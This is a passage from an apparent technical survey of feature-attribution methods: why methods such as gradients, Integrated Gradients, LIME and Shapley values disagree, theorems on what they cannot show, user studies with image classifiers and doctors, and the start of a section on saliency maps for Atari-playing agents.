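Map B is better on sufficiency and map A on comprehensiveness. Both results are correct, because the two criteria measure different properties of the same network.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore argue that the purpose of the explanation must determine the criterion. They examine the notices that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, stating the principal reasons for the decision. A US bank has proposed choosing those reasons by their average Shapley contribution, calculated against a baseline. The form of the notice and the law behind it justify some parts of this procedure but leave others open.

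## Disagreement between methods and proofs of what they cannot show, 2020 to 2026

The main attribution methods give different scores even for a function as simple as the alarm with two smoke detectors, min(1, x1 + x2). At the readings (2, 1), with (0, 0) as the baseline, the results are:

| Method | Scores | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (0, 0) | How fast would the volume change if one reading moved slightly? |
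| Occlusion | (0, 0) | How far would the volume fall if one reading dropped to zero? |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | (2/3, 1/3) | How does the rise divide if each neuron's change is split in proportion to the changes in its inputs? |
| Integrated Gradients | (2/3, 1/3) | How much does each reading add if both grow steadily from zero and arrive together? |
| Shapley values | (1/2, 1/2) | How much does each detector add on average if they switch on in random order? |
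| LIME | from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/2) | Which weights best predict the volume from which detectors are on? |

LIME's scores depend on how strongly its weighting favours masks close to the full input. DeepLIFT's scores are for the version of the alarm with one hidden neuron and can differ for other versions.

Each score is a correct answer to a different question. Deng and colleagues take the differences between methods as a sign that some methods must be unfaithful, but this assumes that only one attribution can be faithful. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which of two methods is correct is usually ill-posed, because it amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. The alarm example supports their view. Still, a user who sees only a heatmap may not know which question it answers, and that question may not be the one the user has in mind.

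### Disagreement in practice

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial companies. Twenty-two almost always ran more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One interviewee recalled a loan denial where two methods gave opposite results on whether a bankruptcy had pushed the prediction towards denial or away from it.

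Nearly all of them thought that raw scores from different methods were not comparable, and instead compared the top features, their order and the signs of their scores. Krishna and colleagues turned these comparisons into six measures. Feature agreement, for example, is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, and rank agreement is the share that also hold the same position. Rank agreement is very strict. If one method ranks the top three features as age, income and debt, and another ranks them as income, debt and age, their feature agreement is 1 and their rank agreement is 0.

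They compared the gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP on four datasets:

- For a neural network trained on seven facts about criminal defendants, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for several defendants.
- Disagreement was generally stronger on loan applications, which had 20 features.
- For a network that sorted news sentences by topic, rank agreement on the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs.
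- For photographs, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed well on which superpixels mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

These models are small by current standards, and the strict measures exaggerate some of the disagreement. Some of it is also harmless. On the defendant data, the gradient agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed with Integrated Gradients, but the two groups disagreed strongly. In a linear model, the first group gives each feature's weight and the second gives the weight times the feature's value, so they differ even when both are exactly right.

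To study how people resolve such conflicts, Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of explanations for the defendants to another 25 people, about half of them from universities. When two explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP 67% of the time and gradient times input only 7%. A third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's reputation, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Choosing by intuition defeats much of the purpose of an explanation, because users will reject explanations that reveal a surprising flaw.

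Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts in their own work. Seven of them used their own rules of thumb to resolve them, and five had no way to do so. Only two proposed measuring faithfulness, and the available measures often give conflicting results too.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) makes agreement between explanation methods part of the training objective, so that developers can control how much the methods disagree. But agreement is weak evidence that the explanations are right, since two methods can fail in the same way. In the alarm example, the gradient and occlusion agree perfectly, but neither explains why the alarm is sounding.

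### The same predictions with a different map

Users must also choose which output to explain, and this choice can matter as much as the method. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, showed that the gradient of a logit can change completely while every prediction stays the same.

Let f_i be the logit of class i, and let g be any function of the input. Adding g(x) to every logit multiplies the top and the bottom of the softmax formula by the same number:

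e^(f_i + g) / Σ_j e^(f_j + g) = (e^g × e^(f_i)) / (e^g × Σ_j e^(f_j)) = p_i.

The probabilities therefore don't change, but the gradient of every logit does:

∇(f_i + g) = ∇f_i + ∇g.

Suppose a network's logits for "cat" and "dog" are x1 and x2. Adding 100 × x3 to both changes the gradient of the "cat" logit from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 100), so x3 gets by far the highest score, although it has no effect on either probability.

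The gradient of the log probability avoids this problem:

∇log p_i = ∇f_i − Σ_j p_j × ∇f_j.

The gradient of a class's log-probability is the gradient of its logit minus the sum of all the logits' gradients, weighted by the class probabilities. Adding the same function g of the input to every logit adds ∇g to the first term. It also adds ∇g to the weighted sum, because the probabilities add up to 1, so the gradient of the log-probability doesn't change. The gradient of the difference between two logits doesn't change either, because ∇g is added to both.

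*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the effect on VGG19, a standard image classifier. Heatmaps computed from the altered network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image almost regardless of the class, while those computed from its probabilities were the same as before the alteration.

The distorted maps still correctly describe the logits, which depend on the added function. The mistake is to treat a logit as the prediction. Many methods use logits, including Simonyan and colleagues' original saliency maps.

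Switching to probabilities has its own problem, because when a network is very confident, the gradient of the log probability is close to zero and small disturbances can dominate the map. Srinivas and Fleuret also point out that adding a tiny, fast ripple to the output can change any gradient. Adding ε × sin(mx) changes the output by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as m × ε. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the output changes by at most 0.001, but the slope can change by 10.

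Nobody adds such functions by accident, but the argument leaves unexplained why logit gradients usually look sensible. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a classifier implicitly learns what images of each class look like. If a logit is read as the logarithm of how likely an image is within a class, up to a constant, its gradient shows which changes would make the image more typical of that class. A gradient map for a cat would then look sensible because the network has learned roughly what cats look like, whether or not it uses that knowledge to tell cats from dogs.

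To test this, they trained versions of a small ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. An extra training objective moved one version's implicit picture of each class closer to the data and another version's further away. They then replaced the pixels that each gradient map ranked lowest and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell less for the first version than for the ordinary network and more for the second, as they had predicted.

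They also used each version's maps to choose which pixels to replace in the ordinary network's input. Maps from the first version worked better than the ordinary network's own maps. This fits their hypothesis, but it is also a reason for caution about the test, because a map computed from one network can apparently score well as an explanation of another. They recommend avoiding logit gradients where possible.

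### Eight methods as linear approximations

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a general explanation for why methods disagree. They show that eight methods all fit a linear model to the network on altered copies of the input. The methods differ in how they alter the input, which defines the neighbourhood where the linear model is fitted, and in whether that model must match the network's outputs or its slopes.

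| Method | Altered copies | What the linear model matches |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Gaussian noise, shrinking to nothing | slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Gaussian noise | slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Gaussian noise | outputs |
| Integrated Gradients | whole input scaled by a factor from 0 to 1 | slopes |
| Gradient times input | whole input scaled by a factor close to 1 | slopes |
| LIME | random masks, weighted by similarity | outputs |
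| Kernel SHAP | random masks with Shapley weights | outputs |
| Occlusion | masks for one feature at a time | outputs |

In the rows that match slopes, each score is the mean of the slopes, because the mean is the single number with the smallest average squared distance from a set of numbers. As the alarm's readings grow from zero, the slopes with respect to the scaling factor average 2/3 for the first detector and 1/3 for the second, which are the Integrated Gradients scores.

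DeepLIFT, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and deconvolution don't fit this scheme.

Han and colleagues also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any linear model can achieve in approximating the network over all inputs. However accurate an explanation is in one neighbourhood, there is another where its error reaches at least d. The explanation is a linear model, so its error must be at least d at some input, and the second neighbourhood can be drawn around that input.

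If the alarm's readings can range from 0 to 2, every linear model is off by at least 0.375 somewhere. The gradient at (2, 1) corresponds to a model that always outputs 1, which is exact near that point but off by 1 when there is no smoke. The theorem mostly formalises the fact that a straight line can't follow a curve everywhere, but it also shows that looking for the best explanation makes no sense until you specify which changes to the input matter.

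In their experiments with a neural network that predicts countries' life expectancy, SmoothGrad and the gradient did best when the test added noise to features, and the other methods did best when it set features to zero. Krishna and colleagues had already found the same two groups among the gradient methods, and Picard and colleagues later proved this split for linear models.

Han and colleagues suggest choosing between methods by whether their explanation of a linear model recovers the model. With continuous features, the gradient, SmoothGrad and C-LIME meet this criterion because they return the weights. The other five methods do not, because they return the weights times the feature values, although a small change to what they fit would correct this for Integrated Gradients and gradient times input. The criterion does not suit someone who asks how much a feature contributed to a linear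 model's output, because the right answer to that question is the weight times the value, which the five methods return.

### No better than guessing

People often read an attribution as a prediction about what would happen if a feature changed. In one study of clinical trials, Liu and colleagues concluded from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the hazard ratio, a measure of survival. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) proves that such conclusions can be no better than guesses.

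The theorem covers every method with two properties. The first is completeness, which here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over a baseline distribution. The second is a form of linearity. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, every feature gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated Gradients and marginal Shapley values have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional Shapley values, which their proof doesn't cover.

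The user wants to know which of two ways the model behaves when one feature moves within a distance δ of its current value. For example, the output might rise or fall as a loan applicant's income rises. The user sees the attribution and then decides, possibly with the help of a coin. Specificity is the chance of deciding correctly when the first behaviour is true, and sensitivity is the chance when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

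specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin flip that ignores the attribution already achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.

Two conditions must hold. The baseline must include some values of the feature outside the interval in question, which it nearly always does. The class of possible models must also contain functions that behave in either way inside the interval and are piecewise linear outside it. ReLU networks of moderate size can represent such functions, but linear models cannot, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly.

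With a single feature, completeness forces the score to be f(x) minus the average output over the baseline. Suppose that x = 2, the baseline is 0 and the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.5. Here are three models:

- Model A outputs x everywhere. Its score is 2 − 0 = 2.
- Model B rises in a straight line from 0 at x = 0 to 2.5 at x = 1.5, then falls with slope −1. It also outputs 2 at x = 2, so its score is 2 as well.
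- Model C is the same as model A inside the interval but outputs 7 at x = 0. Its score is 2 − 7 = −5.

Models A and B have the same score, but one rises and the other falls. Models A and C behave identically near the input but have scores of opposite sign. One can give any behaviour inside the interval any score by bending the function outside it. For several features, one adds functions of this kind, and linearity keeps their scores separate.

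Later summaries sometimes describe the result imprecisely. Sarpong and Commey, for example, call it a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. In fact, Integrated Gradients satisfies both properties in the theorem, but having them doesn't help answer this question.

For any smooth model, the gradient correctly shows whether the output is sensitive to the feature within a small enough distance of the input. Complete and linear methods can fail even at arbitrarily small distances because they still depend on the baseline.

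The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might be more reliable on trained networks, so Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They tested whether attributions could show which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Shapley values and Integrated Gradients were close to chance in almost every case. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but on images all the methods were close to chance. However, the image tests concerned single pixels, and few people need to know the effect of changing one.

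Their remedy is to ask the model directly. To find out whether more smoke at the first detector would make the alarm louder, one can compute f(2.5, 1) and see that it is still 1. They also work out how many such queries a user needs. Suppose that the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, and the user wants to detect a departure of at least ε from a constant output within an interval of length δ. A function that departs by ε and returns must stay away from the constant over a stretch about 2ε/L long. A random query therefore lands in that stretch with probability 2ε/(Lδ), and n queries find it with probability

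1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))^n.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five queries are enough for a 92% chance. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, and ten features need roughly 20,000. This is slow but feasible for a small network, and infeasible for every pixel in a photograph. Users also have to decide what they want to know, which they can avoid when they use a heatmap.

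### Credit for a feature that cannot matter

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, judge Shapley values against a logical definition of relevance. A set of features guarantees a prediction if the prediction stays the same whenever those features keep their values, whatever values the others take. The set is minimal if dropping any feature from it would break the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such minimal set.

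By this standard, both of the alarm's detectors are relevant at (2, 1), because either reading alone guarantees full volume, but occlusion gives both a score of zero.

Their objection to Shapley values is clearest in a classifier with three features that are each 0 or 1. If x1 is 1, the output is x2, and if x1 is 0, the output is x3. For the input (1, 0, 1), the output is 0. The values of x1 and x2 guarantee this, and no other minimal set does, so x3 is irrelevant. If every combination of inputs is equally likely, the average outputs are:

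| Known features | Average output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| x1 | 0.5 |
| x2 | 0.25 |
| x3 | 0.75 |
| x1 and x2 | 0 |
| x1 and x3 | 0.5 |
| x2 and x3 | 0.5 |
| All | 0 |

The Shapley values are −0.25 for x1, −0.375 for x2 and 0.125 for x3. But x3 is irrelevant, which means it is never needed either to keep the prediction or to change it. In their follow-up, *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva therefore warn against concluding that x3 pulls the prediction towards 1 and that changing it could matter. They also found predictions where an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value and a relevant one has a value of zero.

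A defender of Shapley values can reply that the credit given to x3 is justified. Someone who knows only that x3 is 1 should expect an output of 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the Shapley value averages over such states of partial knowledge. Relevance instead concerns which features determine the output when the whole input is known. On this view, the example shows that the two ideas differ, not that either is wrong. But Huang and Marques-Silva have a good point that people often describe Shapley values as measuring a feature's actual influence on the prediction, and x3 has no such influence in this example.

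They propose a different score, based on listing all the minimal sets, that is zero for exactly the irrelevant features. This score is hard to compute for complex models. They argue that any corrected version of Shapley values would probably be hard to compute too, even for some fairly simple classifiers.

They also compared the SHAP program's estimates with exact Shapley values, using classifiers for which they could compute the exact values. The two almost never ranked the features in the same order, so SHAP's users may face approximation errors as well as the conceptual problem.

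### How much does an explanation rule out?

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give the most general of the recent results in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, revised in November 2026. They start from what the user already knows about the model, such as that it is a decision tree. The prediction for one input rules out every model that would have given a different output there, and the explanation may rule out more. They call an explanation informative if it narrows down what the model could predict on a random sample of other inputs.

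This is a low bar, since learning something about a tiny region around the input is enough. Common methods still fail it when the class of possible models is rich:

| Method | Uninformative for | Informative for |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | all differentiable functions, even with a limit on how steep they are | functions with limits on both their slopes and how fast the slopes change |
| Marginal Shapley values | decision trees of any depth | decision trees with limited depth |

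The proof for gradients uses the same idea as Srinivas and Fleuret's ripple. For any model consistent with the prediction, one can change the model in a tiny region around the explained input to give it the required gradient there, without changing its output on any given finite sample of other inputs. Limiting how fast the gradient can change makes this impossible, because a different gradient at the input then also affects the model's behavior nearby.

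Marginal Shapley values depend on more of the input space, but only through the model's average output and its outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with the explained input. A deep tree can still fit any sample with branches narrow enough to avoid all those inputs.

Adding any finite number of explanations doesn't help. If the data occupy only part of the input space, attribution can be a problem even for a simple model. For instance, when two features are always equal, changing the model's output on inputs where they differ can change its Shapley values, even though those inputs never occur.

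This is consistent with Bilodeau and colleagues' result that the gradient is reliable close to the input, because the distance over which it is reliable depends on the model. Without knowing anything about the model's smoothness, a user can't tell whether that distance is large enough to include any other real input.

Günther and colleagues prove these results for tabular data and leave text and language models to future work. Their standard also covers only what a user can conclude with certainty. A trained network is not an arbitrary function, and an explanation might still be evidence that some behaviour is more likely, without ruling anything out. They accept that explanations can be useful for debugging and exploring data, where a wrong conclusion does little harm. For decisions about loans or jobs, they want the explanation to come with information about how simple or stable the model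 is, so that the person affected knows how far to trust the explanation.

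## What people gain from attributions, 2020 to 2026

An explanation may help someone do a job better even if it proves nothing about the model, and experiments with people can measure this. Müller (2024) reviewed 68 such experiments with saliency maps in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*. In some, the maps improved people's performance, but quite commonly they had no effect or even did harm. The choice of attribution method mattered surprisingly little.

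The task mattered more, with maps helping more often when people had to judge the model, for instance by predicting its answers, than when they had to classify images with the model's help. Maps mostly helped people judge the model when it was wrong, and classify images when it was right. Müller also warns against relying on what users say about the maps, because maps often raise people's trust in a model without improving their results.

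### Deciding whether the model is right

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, showed 320 people a photograph, the label that an image classifier had given it and the classifier's confidence. The participants had to say whether the label was correct. One group got no further help, and each of the others got one extra aid:

- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Fong and colleagues' fixed-area masks
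- a heatmap from a program that finds the most striking object and ignores the classifier
- the three most similar training images with the same label.

The classifier had labelled a third of the images correctly and another third wrongly. The remaining third contained tiny alterations that had caused it to mislabel them. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for ImageNet photographs and for a harder set with 120 dog breeds.

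| Extra help | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 61.7 |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6 | 60.6 |
| Fixed-area masks | 73.9 | 56.7 |
| Object finder | 72.1 | 61.7 |
| Similar training images | 76.1 | 57.2 |

On ImageNet, people did no better with the attribution maps than with the object finder, and they did significantly better with similar training images than with Grad-CAM. On dogs, people did significantly worse with either the fixed-area masks or the similar images than with no extra help. Most participants couldn't tell similar breeds apart, and a heatmap over a dog's body doesn't show which detail identifies the breed.

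Classifiers are usually right more than a third of the time, so Nguyen and colleagues also reweighted the results for unaltered photographs to match the full datasets. On ImageNet, a simple rule that accepted every label above a confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score reached 84.8%, and heatmaps raised this to as much as 88.8%. Part of this gain had nothing to do with the classifier, since the object finder's heatmaps also helped. People with attribution maps also tended to accept more labels, which raises accuracy when most labels are right. On photographs of dogs, people with heatmaps did worse than the simple rule.

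The study also checked whether maps that locate the object well, as in the pointing game, help people more. The correlation between how well the maps located the object and people's accuracy was never above 0.22.

### Predicting what the model will do

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether maps teach people how a model behaves. Participants saw 15 images with the model's predictions, in three rounds of five. After each round, they predicted the model's output for seven new images, this time without maps. One group never saw any maps, and a control group saw maps that ignored the model. About 30 people took part in each condition, on each of three datasets:

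- Huskies and wolves, with a model that relied on the background, as in Ribeiro and colleagues' experiment.
- Leaves from two plant families that people can't easily tell apart by shape.
- Two species of fox from ImageNet that the model often confused.

For the huskies and the foxes, half of the model's predictions were wrong, so people couldn't succeed just by recognising the animal. The table gives the percentage of people's predictions that were correct after the last round.

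| Maps during training | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9 | 78.6 | 58.8 |
| Maps that ignore the model | 61.4 | 80.2 | 48.5 |
| Gradient | 73.3 | 82.4 | 58.2 |
| Gradient times input | 67.9 | 79.5 | 62.6 |
| Integrated Gradients | 73.2 | 85.3 | 58.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 78.0 | 86.3 | 61.4 |
| Occlusion | 78.1 | 82.9 | 55.1 |
| Grad-CAM | 84.1 | 82.4 | 54.1 |

Over all three rounds, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with the huskies, and the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients helped with the leaves. No method helped with the foxes, and the maps that ignored the model didn't help on any dataset, so the gains didn't come merely from having something extra to look at.

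Colin and colleagues suggest that a map shows people where to look but not what to look for. That is enough when the model relies on snow in the background, but not when the map highlights the ears of both foxes and the model responds to some difference in their shape. In support of this, they found that maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. Three datasets are too few to establish this, but the dog breeds in Nguyen and colleagues' study fit the same pattern.

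They also compared each method's usefulness with its score on the deletion test. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful to people, and perhaps slightly less useful. A good deletion score therefore gives developers little reason to expect that a method will help users.

### Finding a fault nobody has mentioned

In the husky experiment, the researchers knew about the snow because they had planted it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested whether people can find such a cue when they don't know it exists. They trained some models to rely on an irrelevant cue, such as a text tag in the corner of an image, and checked that adding the cue changed the models' predictions.

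Two hundred people then rated models that classify dog breeds. They said how likely they were to recommend each model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned half of the groups about possible irrelevant cues. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, and a method that lists the most influential training images. These are the median ratings:

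| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led people to reject the faulty model without a warning, and that only TCAV did when they were warned. This is fair, but it slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad. Without a warning, people who saw SmoothGrad maps rated the faulty model one point lower than the sound one, while people who saw no explanation rated both the same. The maps seem to have made people more doubtful without convincing them that anything was wrong.

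A highlighted tag is also weak evidence that the model uses it. The researchers used SSIM to compare gradient maps of tagged images with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. For X-rays of hands, the similarity was 0.65 if the model relied on the tag and 0.56 if it didn't. For dogs, it was 0.71 if the model relied on the tag and 0.76 if it didn't, so the maps were closer to the ideal for the model that didn't rely on the tag. When the cue was a blurred background instead of a tag, it was hard to reveal at all with these methods.

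They advise using attributions to check a specific suspicion, on images that contain the suspected cue and for the class it is supposed to indicate. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown cues after all. But it compares explanations from models that rely on a cue with explanations from models that don't, which someone with only one model can't do.

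### Doctors and medical images

Doctors generally say they want explanations. Wagner and Schlippe (2026) surveyed 33 physicians for *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, and 88% agreed that it is important for AI to explain a diagnosis. But with all types of explanation combined, half of the participants trusted false diagnoses.

A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found the same gap between opinion and performance. Attribution was the most common type of explanation, used in 37 studies, and doctors mostly rated it favourably. The more rigorous studies were less encouraging. In one, 35 neurosurgeons made the right diagnosis 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with an AI's prediction and 88.5% with SmoothGrad maps as well. Nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. When the explanations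 led the surgeons to change a decision, 31% of the changes were wrong.

Some studies report more favourable results, but their designs make the results hard to interpret. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists' accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when they saw Grad-CAM maps, and they read the scans about 25% faster. But they saw each scan without the map first, so a second look at the same scan could explain both changes. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study in which 16 specialists assessed 18 difficult spinal X-rays. A system that showed activation maps for competing diagnoses improved their accuracy, particularly among the more experienced.

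Doctors don't always find the maps plausible either. In *Explainability Through Human-Centric Design for XAI in Lung Cancer Detection* (2025), one radiologist rated explanations of 60 chest X-rays, including LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM maps, and judged most of them clinically irrelevant. Such ratings don't show whether the maps or the classifier are at fault, since a faithful map of a classifier that relies on the wrong features should look irrelevant.

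If so, an odd-looking map might at least warn a doctor that a prediction is wrong. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria tested this idea without human readers in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026). They trained two classifiers on X-rays from one American hospital, then examined about 300,000 decisions per classifier on X-rays from that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Hanoi. For each map, they measured how strongly the scores were concentrated on the chest.

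This measure did little to help find errors. The researchers already had an error detector based on the classifier's confidence, and they scored it by how often it ranked a correct decision above a wrong one. Adding the map measure never raised this score by more than about 0.01. For one classifier, once confidence was taken into account, more concentrated maps went with slightly more errors at the training hospital but fewer in Hanoi. A detector tuned at the training hospital therefore got worse in Hanoi.

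That classifier's confidence was a better guide to which findings were false than the concentration of its maps. In Hanoi, 56.6% of its positive findings were false. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence lowered this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated maps lowered it only to 50.3%. A radiologist could notice more in a map than its concentration, but hospitals that want a warning signal already have the confidence score.

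### How people use the methods now

In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) asked 34 researchers and practitioners to describe a recent project in which they had explained a model. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, with 16 techniques among them. People mostly chose a method because it was easy to implement (52.9%) or popular (47.1%), and only 29.4% mentioned rigorous research behind it.

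Respondents were haphazard in checking whether explanations were correct. The most common method was to compare them with expert knowledge (44.1%), and 23.5% didn't check at all. When asked about difficulties, 44.1% said they hadn't known how to check an explanation's quality. Yet 44.1% said explanations had helped significantly with their goals, and 32.4% said they had helped moderately.

Thirty-four people answered, so each one accounts for about 3 percentage points. Of these people, 70.6% worked at universities. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The answers about usefulness also cover every kind of explanation, not just attribution.

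They also used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, mostly from 2023 and 2024. Feature attribution was the main subject of 18% of the papers, compared with 19% for mechanistic interpretability and 31% for concept-based explanations. New methods were the main contribution of 77% of the papers, but only 11% included a study with users. The model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of 25, so small differences between these figures mean little.

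### Should foundations come first?

Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that researchers have worked in the wrong order, inventing methods before deciding what an explanation is for and how to tell whether it is any good. They don't want work on methods to stop, but they want definitions, testable claims and studies with users to take priority. They discuss three opposing views:

- Many current methods are so flawed that it would be better to abandon them than to build a theory around them. They reply that foundations mean clear goals and tests for future methods, not theorems about existing ones.
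- New methods can help practitioners quickly, even without rigour. They accept this but expect sound principles to achieve more in the long run.
- Theory can follow practice, as it did in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had benchmarks that showed whether a new method was better, and explainability has no such signal.

The last reply is convincing because tests of faithfulness agree poorly with each other and with usefulness to people. The best evidence for the second view is that maps have led people to real faults. With LIME, people noticed that a newsgroup classifier relied on message headers, and with Integrated Gradients they found a design flaw in a network that screened molecules. They could confirm both faults without trusting the maps, by testing the classifier on other text and by inspecting the network's design. An unreliable method can still be valuable if its suggestions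 are easy to check. But we can't tell from these successes how many faults the maps missed or how many false leads they produced. Finding that out takes the kind of study that Moshkovitz and colleagues are asking for.

### Attribution in AI safety

Barez, Wu and colleagues reach a similar verdict in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their November 2026 survey of interpretability for AI safety. They consider attribution useful for triage, debugging and initial auditing because it scales and shows which words or pixels influenced an output. Studies with people support its use for debugging more than for triage, at least for X-rays, where confidence was better than attribution at identifying the predictions that needed a second look.

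Barez and colleagues consider attribution insufficient on its own for explaining a model's internal computation. Scores for the words in a prompt may show which of them affected an answer, but not whether the model had a hidden objective. Barez and colleagues recommend mechanistic methods for that question, for verifying that a model lacks a dangerous capability, and for guarantees that must hold beyond the tested inputs. Those methods take far more time and computing, and their explanations are often incomplete.

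## Saliency maps for game-playing agents, 2015 to 2018

Reinforcement learning trains networks to act, so their outputs affect their later inputs. From 2015 on, researchers made saliency maps for such networks, mostly ones trained to play games for the Atari 2600, an early home console. Formulas developed for photographs work on game screens with few changes, but their assumptions fit much less well.

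### Learning from rewards

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a game. At each step it receives a state s, which describes the situation, and chooses an action a. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, such as the points just scored. The agent's policy is the function that maps each state to an action or to a probability for each action.

Training aims for a high return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted:

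R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a third reward of 10 adds 8.1 to the return.

The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The difference, Q(s,a) − V(s), is the advantage of the action.

Q-learning estimates action values from experience. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule as

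Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)),

where s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α is the learning rate. Suppose the current estimate is 5, the action earns a reward of 1, and the best action in the next state has a value of 10. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 9 = 10. With α = 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.5. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that takes the screen as input and outputs an estimated value for every action.

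Actor-critic agents learn a policy directly. The actor produces a logit for each action, which softmax turns into probabilities, and the critic estimates the state value. Li, Sycara and Iyer (2018) explain in *Object-sensitive Deep Reinforcement Learning* that the advantage scales the actor's updates. Training therefore makes an action more likely if its outcome was better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it was worse.

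### Five assumptions that fit agents badly

An agent violates or strains each of the five assumptions behind the definition of attribution.

1. One scalar output of a fixed function is what needs explaining. An agent's network has several outputs, and even the value of the chosen action mixes two things, how good the situation is and how good the action is. Suppose that Q(s, left) = 10x1 + x2 and Q(s, right) = 10x1 − x2. The gradient of Q(s, left) is (10, 1), so x1 gets ten times the score of x2, although x1 has no effect on which action is better. The gradient of the difference between the two action values is (0, 2), which gives all the credit to x2. Real agents can be even more lopsided. Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, report that in the submarine game Seaquest, the values of the best and second-best actions differed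 by about 0.04 on average, while the average state value was about 15.

2. The input splits into features that one can vary separately. A single frame doesn't show which way a ball is moving, so a DQN typically receives the last four frames, and some other agents have a memory. Suppose an agent predicts a ball's next position as 2p − q, where p is the current position and q the previous one. With p = 5 and q = 4, the prediction is 6. Raising p by 1 raises the prediction by 2, because the ball now also seems to be moving faster. The speed is a difference between frames, so it doesn't belong to any one pixel. If the agent has a memory, blurring the ball in the current frame may also have little effect, because the memory still holds its earlier positions.

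3. A feature can meaningfully be absent. A game draws each frame from an underlying game state, such as the positions of the ball and the paddles. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, point out that saliency methods change the pixels in ways that don't fit this process. Erasing a pellet from Pac-Man's maze gives a frame that could occur, since Pac-Man eats pellets. But no state of Pong produces a blurred ball or a missing paddle.

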